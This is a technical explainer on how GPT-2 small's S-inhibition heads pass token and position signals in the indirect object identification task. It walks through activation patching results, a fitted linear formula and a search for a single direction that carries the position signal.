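# Token and position signals from S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification

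## The task, the heads and the two candidate signals

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Four components known as S-inhibition heads keep later components from copying "John". They do this by passing on both the name to avoid ("John") and the position to avoid (the second of the two names). On the standard prompts for this task, the position signal has the larger effect.

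The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It became a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads. Most of the labels used below come from that paper. The indirect object (IO) is the name to predict, here Mary. The subject (S) is the repeated name, here John, and S1 and S2 are its first and second mentions. The model reads text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. END is the last token of the prompt, the "to" at which the model makes its prediction. In an ABB prompt the indirect object comes first, as above, and in a BAB prompt ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") it comes second.

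### Measuring the behaviour

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit for IO minus the logit for S, both at END. A difference of $x$ makes IO $e^x$ times as probable as S. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The model gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. Their probabilities are 70% and 4.5%.

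Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 English first names, each a single token. Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and IO outscored S in 99.3% of them. This percentage compares only the two names, so it isn't the model's accuracy. A third word can outscore both, and the mean probability of IO was only 49%. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that IO outscored S in about 99% of one set of prompts but was the top prediction in only about 91%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on its own prompts.

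The logit difference is the better measure of which name the model avoids, because it doesn't depend on whether the sentence calls for a name at all. It still includes baseline differences between names. In TransformerLens' notebook, the model's last normalisation step alone adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence. Averaging over prompts in which each name plays both roles cancels this bias.

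### The parts of the model that matter

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, a block that processes each token position separately. At every position, the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of the token's embedding and an embedding for its position in the text. Each head and each MLP then adds its output to the vector, and later components read the total.

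Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. A head forms a query vector at the receiving position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is the attention score for that key's position. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then writes the weighted sum of the values into the residual stream at the receiving position. The query and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, while the values determine its content. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

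The main experimental tool is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, stores an activation (say, the output of one head), then runs the model on a second prompt with the stored value in place of the usual one. If the logit difference falls, the activation carried something the task depends on. A head's output can reach the logits directly or through one or more later heads, and activation patching does not distinguish between these routes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one head passes to a chosen receiver.

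### Tracing the heads back from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using patches from prompts in which three unrelated names replace the original two, so that no name repeats. They first patched the direct path from each head at END to the logits, and the logit difference dropped sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They called these name mover heads because they attend from END to IO, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy what they attend to. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

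The prediction therefore depends largely on where the name mover heads attend, and values, keys and queries could each influence these heads. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because they seem just to copy the name, and the keys because IO appears early in the sentence and its key probably holds little that is specific to the task. The architecture gives a stronger reason to set the keys aside. Each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys at "Mary" and the first "John" cannot contain any information about which name will repeat. Replacing S2 with "Mary" flips the right answer but leaves both keys unchanged. The information that determines whether the heads favour IO or S1 must therefore enter through the query at END.

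For each earlier head, the search then went as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on its three-name counterpart, and save every head's output on both.
2. Run the original prompt again with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except the head under test, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Record the queries that the name mover heads would form.
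3. Run the original prompt once more with only those queries replaced, and let everything after them follow normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched run, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching all four paths together raised the name mover heads' attention to S1 and lowered their attention to IO, which is why Wang and colleagues called the four S-inhibition heads. These heads attend from END mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51. They move information that earlier heads have written at the second "John" to the end of the sentence.

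Other methods support this list. TransformerLens' notebook uses plain activation patching on eight prompts and finds the same four heads. It also finds that they matter through their values and that the relevant information moves from S2 to END in layers 7 and 8. *Talking Heads* (2024) treats the link from these four heads to name mover 9.9 as a channel that one head's output matrix writes to and another's query matrix reads from. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the model's weights into simpler components and finds that head 8.6 suppresses names and pronouns in the attention pattern of 9.6.

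Knowing that the four heads attend to S2 does not settle what they carry away from it. The residual stream at the second "John" holds the fact that the token is "John", and by layer 7 it also holds information about where "John" came up before. Wang and colleagues proposed that the S-inhibition heads output both:

- The **token signal** is information about which name the subject is. Its effect is to lower attention to that name wherever it occurs.
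- The **position signal** is information about where S1 is. Its effect is to lower attention to that place whatever name stands there.

In an ordinary prompt, the token and position signals always agree because the name to avoid is at the position to avoid. Their effects therefore can't be separated by observing the model do the task correctly. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from edited prompts in which one or both signals had changed, and found that position had the larger effect.

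### How a signal in the query can move attention

A little algebra helps to see what each signal needs in order to work. Take one name mover head, and write the residual stream at END, just before that head reads it, as a sum of three vectors:

$$r = b + t_S + p_o$$

Here $b$ is a base that stands for everything else about the sentence, $t_S$ depends only on which name the subject is, and $p_o$ depends only on the order $o$, ABB or BAB. Let $t_S$ average to zero over names and $p_o$ average to zero over the two orders. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the head multiplies $r$ by its query matrix $W_Q$, so the query is a sum of three parts as well:

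$$q = W_Q b + W_Q t_S + W_Q p_o = q_b + q_t + q_p$$

The attention score at position $j$ is $q \cdot k_j / 8$, where $k_j$ is the key there. (The 8 is the square root of 64, the length of the query and key vectors.) The choice between the two names depends on the difference between their scores:

$$s_{IO} - s_{S1} = \tfrac{1}{8}\,(q_b + q_t + q_p)\cdot(k_{IO} - k_{S1})$$

Now split the keys too. Suppose that each name's key is a common part plus a part $n$ for the name plus a part $m$ for its place in the sentence. The common part cancels in the subtraction:

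$$k_{IO} - k_{S1} = (n_{IO} - n_S) + (m_{IO} - m_{S1})$$

Multiplying out gives six terms, and four of them vanish on average over a balanced set of prompts. The base times the name difference changes sign when the two names trade roles. So does the position part times the name difference. The base times the place difference, and the token part times the place difference, change sign when the order switches between ABB and BAB. What survives is

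$$\overline{s_{IO} - s_{S1}} = \tfrac{1}{8}\,\overline{q_t\cdot(n_{IO} - n_S)} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{8}\,\overline{q_p\cdot(m_{IO} - m_{S1})}$$

with the bars standing for averages.

The first term is the effect of the token signal, which depends on the keys containing information about the name. If the keys at "Mary" and "John" differed only in position, $n_{IO} - n_S$ would be zero, and an "avoid John" signal in the query would have no effect, however clear it was. For the signal to work, the token part for John must have a strongly negative product with John's key and a product near zero with Mary's, and the same must hold for every other name in the set.

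The second term requires keys that encode place or order, and it does not depend on the names. It is also simpler than the first term, because $p_o$ takes only two values and they average to zero, so one is the negative of the other. Going from ABB to BAB flips the signs of both $q_p$ and $m_{IO} - m_{S1}$, which leaves their product unchanged. A single direction in activation space could therefore carry the whole position signal, with the sign distinguishing the two orders.

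To illustrate how the parts combine with invented numbers, suppose the scores at "Mary" and "John" start out equal, the token part lowers the score of any key that carries "John" by 1, and the position part lowers the score of the second name by 2. In the opening example, John's score falls by 3 and Mary's stays the same, so Mary gets about 20 times as much attention as John. If only the position part is reversed, so that it lowers the score of the first name by 2, Mary's score falls by 2 and John's by 1, and John gets more attention. If only the token part is reversed, Mary's score ends up 1 higher than John's, so Mary still gets more attention, but by a smaller margin.

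Real activations split up roughly this way. Makelov and colleagues (2024) took 20,000 prompts and described each activation in the circuit as an overall mean plus one vector for the IO name, one for the S name and one for the order. They got each vector by averaging the activations of all prompts that share that value. They then multiplied each part of head 10.0's queries by each part of its keys. Nearly all the products clustered around zero. The exceptions were subject with subject at S1, order with order at both names, and IO with IO at the IO position, which the algebra above leaves out. This last product is negative, so head 10.0 lowers its attention scores for both names, and in effect only the order distinguishes them. The other two name mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9, do not have this extra term. They seem to be its source, since they have already written the IO name at END by the time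 layer 10 reads it. The S-inhibition heads contribute the subject and order parts, as this account predicts.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied one route in more detail, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 into the query of 9.9. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Eight pairs of query and key directions explained 62% of the variance in this route's contribution to the attention score at the second name. The key directions were active on names that follow "and", which is one way a name can be in "second place". The pairs lowered the second name's score on ABB prompts, where that name is S1, and raised it on BAB prompts, where it is IO. "Inhibition" is therefore not always the right word, although lowering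 S1's score and raising IO's have the same effect on the difference between them.

### Why the two parts should add, and only roughly

Patching the S-inhibition heads at END changes the query there but not the keys at the two names, because those positions come earlier in the text. With the keys fixed, the attention score is a linear function of the query, so the effects of changing the token part and the position part add. This holds as long as the residual stream is a sum of the two parts, with no separate term for a combination such as "John in second place". Makelov and colleagues tested something close to this assumption by fitting a more flexible model with separate vectors for each combination of name and order. It reproduced the activations in almost the same way as the simple sum.

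Layer normalisation is the first reason the result does not hold exactly. Before a head reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so changing the token part also slightly stretches or shrinks the position part. The distortion is probably small. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the divisors vary little between examples, so they treated the step from the residual stream to the attention score as approximately linear.

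The softmax matters more. The ratio of attention on IO to attention on S1 is exactly $e^{s_{IO}-s_{S1}}$, so the two signals add in the logarithm of that ratio, not in the attention weights, which determine how much of each name the head copies. If the head attended only to these two positions, raising the score difference from 0 to 1 would increase IO's share from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 3 to 4 would increase the share only from 95% to 98%. A signal can therefore look weak just because the other one has already given IO most of the attention.

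Interventions affect the rest of the network as well as the attention weights. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A patch that redirects the name mover heads may cause similar adjustments, and the algebra above doesn't guarantee that these are additive.

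## Separating the two signals by editing prompts and patching the heads

To tell the token signal from the position signal, Wang and colleagues created runs in which the two conflict. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced the outputs of its four S-inhibition heads with those heads' outputs on an edited version of the sentence.

### Six versions of one sentence

In the base prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the repeated name and first appears after Mary. Wang and colleagues edited the prompt in three ways, alone and in combination.

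One edit replaces both people's names with random new ones, using the same new name for both mentions of the subject. If Alice replaces Mary and Bob replaces John, the repeated name is now Bob, but its first mention still comes second. Another edit swaps IO and S1 and leaves S2 unchanged. John is still the repeated name, but its first mention has moved from second place to first. The last edit puts the indirect object's name at S2, so that Mary gives the drink and John receives it. Mary is now the repeated name, and its first mention comes first, so both signals have changed.

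Combining these edits gives three versions of the token signal and two of the position signal. A signal is "inverted" when it counts against Mary, the right answer on the base prompt, or against Mary's position.

| Token signal | Position signal | Prompt that supplies the heads' outputs | Edit | What the heads signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | None | Avoid John, avoid the second name |
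| Random | Original | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | New names | Avoid Bob, avoid the second name |
| Inverted | Original | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Swap IO and S1, and put IO at S2 | Avoid Mary, avoid the second name |
| Original | Inverted | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Swap IO and S1 | Avoid John, avoid the first name |
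| Random | Inverted | When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | New names, then swap | Avoid Bob, avoid the first name |
| Inverted | Inverted | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Put IO at S2 | Avoid Mary, avoid the first name |

These edits are easy to confuse. Swapping the first two names changes two tokens but only the position signal, while replacing the single token at S2 changes both signals. Inverting only the token signal requires both edits, which together exchange "Mary" and "John" throughout the sentence. Labels for the edits also vary between publications, so the safest way to identify an edit is to check which name repeats in the edited sentence and whether it comes first or second in the opening pair of names.

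So far, "position" is only a label for whatever the swap changes. Makelov and colleagues describe it as whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. But the swap also changes the distance between S1 and S2, so these six prompts can't show whether the order or the distance matters.

### The patch, step by step

1. Draw a base prompt. Wang and colleagues chose names from their list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. They wrote all 15 templates with the indirect object second, and made the ABB versions by swapping the first two names.
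2. Write the edited version. Keep the template, the place and the object. Every inserted word is one token long, so END has the same index in both prompts.
3. Run the model on the edited prompt and store the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at END.
4. Run the model on the base prompt, put the stored outputs in place of the heads' own, and recompute everything that follows.
5. Record the logit difference using the base prompt's names. In the example this is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", whatever names the edited prompt contains.
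6. Repeat over many base prompts, with both orders equally common, and average.

The patch that inverts position only uses stored outputs from the prompt that begins "When John and Mary". These outputs signal "avoid John" and "avoid the first name". In the second run, the name mover heads read these signals from the residual stream at END, but their keys come from the base prompt, where Mary is first and John second. The token signal therefore counts against John and the position signal against Mary, and the sign of the logit difference shows which has the greater effect.

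Running the model on the edited prompts without patching would not produce this conflict, because each is an ordinary IOI prompt with its own right answer, and its signals agree. Wang and colleagues came closest to a conflict in unpatched text when they repeated both names, adding a sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives away the milk. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model scored S above IO in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence repeated S instead, the difference was 3.64 and the model scored S higher in only 0.4% of cases. Repeating both names confuses the model but can't separate the signals. The S-inhibition heads attend to both S2 and the second mention of IO, so their output probably mixes two names and two positions.

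Using ordinary edited prompts makes the patching results easier to interpret. *Input Swap Graphs*, a post on automating this kind of analysis, distinguishes patches that use a component's value on another input from patches that use a corrupted value. ROME, a study of how language models store facts, uses the second kind. A component may never produce the corrupted value in practice, which makes any effect on later layers hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues patched in only values that the four heads produce when the model does the task normally. The combination is still unusual, because the rest of the network is processing the base prompt.

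### The results and the linear formula

Wang and colleagues reported these mean logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal | Effect of inverting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 | 4.41 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 | 4.93 |

When the two signals conflict, the position signal has the larger effect on the model's answer. Inverting only the position signal makes the model prefer John, the wrong answer, on average, while inverting only the token signal leaves it preferring Mary by 1.77. Inverting both produces almost the mirror image of the original result, so changing the four heads' output is enough to reverse the model's choice.

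The two effects are also nearly additive. Inverting position alone lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and inverting the token alone lowers it by 1.78. Inverting both lowers it by 6.71, close to the sum of 6.32.

Wang and colleagues summarised the pattern with a formula. Let $S_{pos}$ be 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it is inverted. Let $S_{tok}$ be 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted signal. Then

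$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

The algebra in the previous section gives a reason for these codes. Let $T$ be the average, over unedited prompts, of the token part of the attention score difference, $q_t\cdot(n_{IO}-n_S)/8$. Inverting the token signal replaces John's token part in the query with Mary's and leaves the keys unchanged. In a balanced set of prompts, every pair of names appears in both roles, so the average becomes exactly $-T$. A random name has no systematic relation to either key, so its average is zero. The same reasoning gives 1 and −1 for position. This argument applies only to attention scores, so measurements are needed to show whether the logit difference follows the same pattern.

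Anyone can recover the coefficients from the six numbers by least squares, which picks the values that minimise the sum of squared errors. The codes make this easy. $S_{pos}$ and $S_{tok}$ each sum to zero over the six conditions, and so does their product, so each coefficient has its own formula:

$$\hat a_{pos}=\frac{\sum y\,S_{pos}}{\sum S_{pos}^2}=\frac{3.55+2.45+1.77+0.99+1.96+3.16}{6}=2.31$$

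$$\hat a_{tok}=\frac{\sum y\,S_{tok}}{\sum S_{tok}^2}=\frac{3.55-1.77-0.99+3.16}{4}=0.99$$

Here $y$ is the measured logit difference. The position coefficient is half the average effect of inverting position, and the token coefficient is half the average effect of inverting the token. (That 0.99 also appears in the table, with a minus sign, is a coincidence.)

The errors of this formula have a pattern:

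| Token, position | Measured | Formula | Error | Error with a constant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, original | 3.55 | 3.30 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Random, original | 2.45 | 2.31 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| Inverted, original | 1.77 | 1.33 | +0.44 | +0.17 |
| Original, inverted | −0.99 | −1.33 | +0.34 | +0.06 |
| Random, inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| Inverted, inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | +0.14 | −0.14 |

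All six errors are positive. Their mean is 0.28, or 7.8% of the baseline, slightly more than the 7% that Wang and colleagues state. Errors that all have the same sign mean that the formula lacks a constant. Adding one leaves both coefficients unchanged, again because the codes sum to zero, and its best value is the mean of the six measurements:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 0.28 + 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

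The mean absolute error drops to 0.10, or 2.8% of the baseline. In this version, position accounts for about 65% of the logit difference on unedited prompts and the token for about 28%. The remaining 8% does not depend on either edit.

The constant is a preference for IO that remains when the two signals cancel. A general preference for some names over others cannot explain it, because each name appears as both IO and S. Something outside the four heads probably still carries information about which name the base prompt repeats, since patching does not change the second "John" or any other head that reads from it.

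A 2025 refit of the same formula gave

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 0.048 + 2.005\,S_{pos} + 0.768\,S_{tok}$$

Both coefficients are smaller than in the 2022 results, as is the logit difference the formula predicts for unedited prompts, 2.82. Position still has the larger effect, at 2.6 times that of the token, compared with 2.3 times in 2022. The constant is now close to zero, so the earlier value of 0.28 may have depended more on the particular prompts than on the model.

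### How strong is the evidence that the effects add?

The token effect is 1.78 when the position signal is original and 2.17 when it is inverted. If a term for the product $S_{pos}S_{tok}$ is added to the formula, its coefficient is only about −0.10. These results are weaker evidence that the signals act independently than they appear to be, because much of the agreement would arise even if the signals did not act independently.

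To see why, suppose that the position signal shifts the attention scores by $p$, the token signal shifts them by $t$, and some curve $f$ turns the total shift into a logit difference. If $f$ treats IO and S1 alike, then $f(-x)=-f(x)$. The token effect is $f(p+t)-f(p-t)$ with the position signal original and $f(-p+t)-f(-p-t)$ with it inverted. These are equal for every such $f$, even one that flattens sharply. The similarity of 1.78 and 2.17 therefore shows that the network treats the two names roughly alike, but it is little evidence of whether equal changes in the signals have equal effects.

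The random names provide a better test of saturation. If the softmax made the curve flatten at high values, $f(p)$ would lie above the midpoint between $f(p+t)$ and $f(p-t)$. With position original, the random names gave 2.45, which is below the midpoint of 3.55 and 1.77, 2.66. With position inverted, they gave −1.96 and the midpoint is −2.08, so the result is again closer to zero than flattening would predict. The six means therefore show no sign of saturation. Random names could hide a little of it, since each name shifts the scores slightly one way or the other, and averaging such shifts over a flattening curve pulls the mean towards zero.

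### The name mover heads' attention

The proposed mechanism works by changing where the name mover heads attend, so Wang and colleagues also plotted those heads' average attention after two of the patches. When both signals were inverted, the heads attended to S1 instead of IO and copied the subject's name. Attention shifted only partly from IO to S1 when the names were random and the position signal was intact.

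This rules out the explanation that the logit difference fell because unfamiliar outputs from the S-inhibition heads disrupted the later layers in some general way. General disruption would push the preference towards zero, but it would not make the name mover heads attend to the wrong name as strongly as they had attended to the right one. The plots don't cover the patches in which the signals conflict, which would have been the most direct check on their relative strength in attention.

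Wang and colleagues conclude that the two signals fully account for the average difference between the name mover heads' attention to IO and their attention to S1. If so, the constant of 0.28 probably reaches the logits by some route other than these heads' attention.

### What patching whole heads includes

Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by path patching, which holds the other heads fixed. That method would miss interactions among the later heads, which depend on one another, so for this experiment they replaced the S-inhibition heads' whole output and let the change affect the rest of the network. The coefficients 2.31 and 0.99 are therefore totals over every route from the four heads to the logits, including some routes with opposing effects.

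Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names, as the name mover heads do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads and suggest that they help the model avoid confident mistakes. If a patch redirects both the name mover heads and the negative name mover heads from Mary to John, the negative heads start to lower John's logit, which offsets part of the change. The signals' effect on the three name mover heads alone could therefore be larger than the coefficients indicate.

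The backup name mover heads, which take over the copying if the main name mover heads fail, also complicate the total. Wang and colleagues selected eight, which differ in behaviour. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble the name mover heads and probably respond to the same signals. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both, while 11.2 favours S1. Head contributions also change with the state of the network. After Wang and colleagues disabled the three name mover heads, the effect of 10.7 on the logit difference switched from negative to positive. A patch that only redirects the name mover heads may cause smaller changes of the same kind.

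Whole-head patching also includes the direct route from the S-inhibition heads to the logits. After the same knockout, S-inhibition heads were among those that raised the logit difference directly. The direct route can favour Mary over John only through the token signal, because the logits give one score per word and position information such as "avoid the second name" has no systematic link to any word. Some of the 0.99 may therefore come from lowering John's logit directly, without changing attention. Patching only the path into the name mover heads' queries, in each of the six conditions, would show how much.

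The whole-head measurement is still valid for estimating how much the model's output depends on each signal when the rest of the network can respond. It is a less direct measure of how strongly each signal influences the name mover heads.

### Random names, inverted names and the missing neutral position

When the heads' outputs are patched in from a prompt with a random name, such as Bob, they carry a signal to avoid a name that isn't in the original sentence. This patch measures how much the model loses when the token signal is irrelevant. Using an inverted name instead changes the signal to "avoid Mary", which tests how far a wrong token signal can push the model towards John.

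When the position signal is original, switching from the original name to a random one lowers the logit difference by 1.10, and switching from a random name to the inverted one lowers it by another 0.68. When the position signal is inverted, the two drops are 0.97 and 1.20. The average drops are nearly equal, at 1.04 and 0.94, which supports coding a random name as zero.

No such check exists for position, because the repeated name comes either first or second in every IOI prompt, and neither order is neutral in the way a random name is. Patching from a prompt with no repeated name would not provide a neutral case, because it would also remove the token signal. The coefficient of 2.31 is half the difference between the values measured for the two orders, and it equals the position signal's contribution only if the neutral value lies halfway between them.

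Comparing the random-name result with the inverted-position result is therefore a mistake, because the first comes from removing a signal and the second from reversing one. The first lowers the logit difference by 1.10 and the second by 4.54, which would make position seem four times as strong. Reversing the position signal has 2.6 times the effect of reversing the token signal when the other signal is original, and 2.3 times on average over the table.

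### What the averages hide

Each of the six results is a mean over many prompts, and very different sets of prompts could produce the same means. Suppose the model used only the position signal on 70% of prompts and only the token signal on the other 30%, with a coefficient of 3.3 in both cases. The average coefficients would be $0.7\times3.3=2.31$ for position and $0.3\times3.3=0.99$ for the token, exactly as published, even though the model never used both signals on the same prompt.

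This extreme case is unlikely, and a histogram could rule it out. If it were true, the individual results in the condition with the token original and position inverted would cluster at 3.3 and −3.3, with none near the mean. The table of means cannot rule out this case or the many milder versions in which the balance shifts from prompt to prompt.

Variengien, a co-author of the 2022 study, acknowledged in an online discussion that the team had always averaged over the full set of prompts and had not studied how individual examples differ. Variengien thought that different templates might use variations of the same circuit, and that meaning could play a part. For instance, the recipient of a bone could plausibly be "a dog", whereas a person's name is more likely if the object is a kiss.

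In a later comment, Variengien put the standard deviation of the unpatched logit difference at around 30% of its mean, or about 1.1, which is larger than the token coefficient. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.08. That would make an interaction of 0.10 hard to distinguish from noise, but not a constant of 0.28. Wang and colleagues gave no error bars for the six means, and patched runs may vary more than unpatched ones.

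Variengien suspected that different names trigger different internal structures, and there is some evidence that names matter. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a post based on a search through millions of prompts, found that GPT-2 small often fails when the subject is Lisa and the indirect object is Katie. The model also did poorly with several other indirect objects when Lisa was the subject. A token signal for "Lisa" that also lowered attention to "Katie" would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how readily the model predicts the two names.

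Name-specific variation should affect the token coefficient more than the position coefficient, because the token signal needs a different value for each of 100 names, while the position signal takes only two values. The average of 0.99 may therefore combine names for which the token signal works well with names for which it hardly works. Anyone repeating the experiment can check this by reporting the token effect for each subject name, and both effects for each template and order.

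### A coefficient measures effect, not information

The position coefficient, 2.31, is more than twice the token coefficient, 0.99, but the experiment does not measure how much information the S-inhibition heads carry about each. Identifying one of 100 equally likely names takes about 6.6 bits, while telling two orders apart takes one bit. The heads could transmit the subject's name perfectly, and so carry far more information about the token than about position, even though the token coefficient is smaller.

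The size of an effect also depends on the components that receive the signal. For example, head 10.0 in practice separates the two names only by their order, so even a clear token signal would have little influence through it.

*Detection Without Suppression* (2026) examines another model, Pythia-160M, whose accuracy on IOI falls below chance for a period early in training. During that period, the model's accuracy is 41%, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, classifies the name at S2 as repeated or not with 99% accuracy. For comparison, a probe on the same model with random, untrained weights reaches about 89%. Replacing S2 with a name that does not repeat raises the logit difference by 0.94 during this period, but lowers it by 4.13 after the model's accuracy has recovered. The information about repetition is available both times, but its effect on the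 output changes sign.

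## Finding the position signal along a single direction

The position signal has only two values, so a single direction in activation space could carry all of it, as the algebra above suggested. The whole-head patches replaced four vectors of 768 numbers each, which is far more than a single direction.

In their 2023 study of subspaces, Makelov and colleagues searched for a single direction along which ABB and BAB activations differ across names and sentences. The averages of any two groups differ along some direction, but this one would be interesting if it worked for every pair of names and every sentence, and if later heads read it. No single direction would work if the activations differed one way when the subject is John and another way when it is Lisa.

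### Patching one coordinate

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1. The coordinate of an activation $x$ along $v$ is the dot product $v\cdot x$. To patch along $v$ from a source prompt A into a base prompt B, the experimenter computes

$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

The result has the source's coordinate along $v$ and the base's values in the 767 perpendicular directions. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a larger subspace, the formula for that subspace is $x_B + VV^\top(x_A - x_B)$.

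A linear approximation shows what such a patch can do. Let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between a name mover head's attention scores at the two names, and let $\Delta = x_A - x_B$. Replacing the whole activation changes the score difference by about $g\cdot\Delta$, while patching along $v$ changes it by

$$(g\cdot v)\,(v\cdot\Delta)$$

The first factor is how strongly the head reads $v$, and the second is how much the two prompts differ along it. The patch has no effect if either factor is zero.

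If $v$ points along either $g$ or $\Delta$, the product equals $g\cdot\Delta$, so patching one dimension has the same effect as replacing all 768. The effect is largest when $v$ points midway between $g$ and $\Delta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, this largest effect is $|g||\Delta|(1+\cos\theta)/2$, compared with $|g||\Delta|\cos\theta$ for the full replacement. At 60 degrees, the two effects are $0.75|g||\Delta|$ and $0.5|g||\Delta|$. The midway direction gives a larger effect because it keeps the part of the change that contributes to the effect and leaves out a part that opposes it. A one-dimensional patch can therefore have more effect than the full replacement without containing any more information about position.

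### Two ways to search

Makelov and colleagues searched the residual stream at END just after layer 8. By that point all four S-inhibition heads have written their output, and no name mover head has read it yet.

They computed their first direction, $v_{\text{grad}}$, from the three name mover heads. For each prompt and head, they took the gradient of the difference between the attention scores at the third and fifth tokens, where the two names appear in all their sentences. They averaged these gradients over the heads and, according to the conference version of the paper, over 2,000 prompts, then rescaled the result to length 1.

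Averaging the gradient over prompts isolates position. Ignoring normalisation, the gradient on a single prompt is $W_Q^\top(k_{\text{first}} - k_{\text{second}})/8$. The name parts of the keys vary from prompt to prompt and roughly cancel in the average, while the difference between the places stays the same and remains. This requires subtracting by place, first minus second. If we subtracted by role, S minus IO, the place part would change sign between ABB and BAB prompts, and averaging over both orders would cancel the position signal too.

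The second direction, $v_{\text{resid}}$, comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. DAS assumes nothing about which heads matter. It uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model answer as if a chosen variable had the source prompt's value. Here the variable is the order of IO and S, and the training goes as follows:

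1. Draw a base prompt and a source prompt. In half the pairs, both prompts use the same two names. In the other half, all four names are different.
2. Rotate both activations with a learned rotation matrix, copy the source's first coordinate into the base, and rotate back. This is the same as patching along one unit vector.
3. Let the model finish, and compare the logits of the base prompt's two names. If the two prompts have the same order, the target is IO. If the orders differ, the target is S.
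4. Adjust the rotation to raise the target's logit relative to the other name's. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the base is the opening example, with Mary first and John repeated, and the source begins "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob". The source's position signal is "avoid the first name". In the base sentence that means avoiding Mary, so the target is John. A direction that carried the subject's name would copy "avoid Bob" into a sentence that doesn't contain Bob, which wouldn't help the model predict John. Training on pairs with four different names therefore favors a direction that carries position.

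Several hundred pairs were enough, and using more made essentially no difference. But the objective has no upper limit, so it rewards any direction that raises the target's logit, even beyond the level that replacing the full activation would reach.

Makelov and colleagues split 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places evenly between training and test sets. They trained on two sentence templates, one about an argument and one about having fun somewhere, and tested on a third, about working together. A direction that relied on particular names or the wording of the training sentences would have failed the test. They computed the gradient direction on prompts from the test distribution, so it had no separate test data, but it has much less opportunity to overfit because they did not tune it to produce a particular answer.

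DAS can overfit when trained on little data. When Makelov and colleagues trained it on one template with only two names, the directions it found did much better on the training prompts than on the full test set. Even then, DAS found strong directions in the residual stream only around layer 8, where the effect was largest.

### How far one direction moves the answer

To score a patch, Makelov and colleagues used the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

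$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

They computed it for each prompt and then averaged the results. A value of 0% means the patch had no effect, 100% means the model gives both names the same probability, and anything higher means it gives the wrong name a higher probability. In every test pair, the source and base differed only in the order of the first two names, so the token signal stayed the same.

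| What the patch replaces | Dimensions | FLDD | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream at END after layer 8 | 768 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| $v_{\text{grad}}$ | 1 | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| $v_{\text{resid}}$ | 1 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

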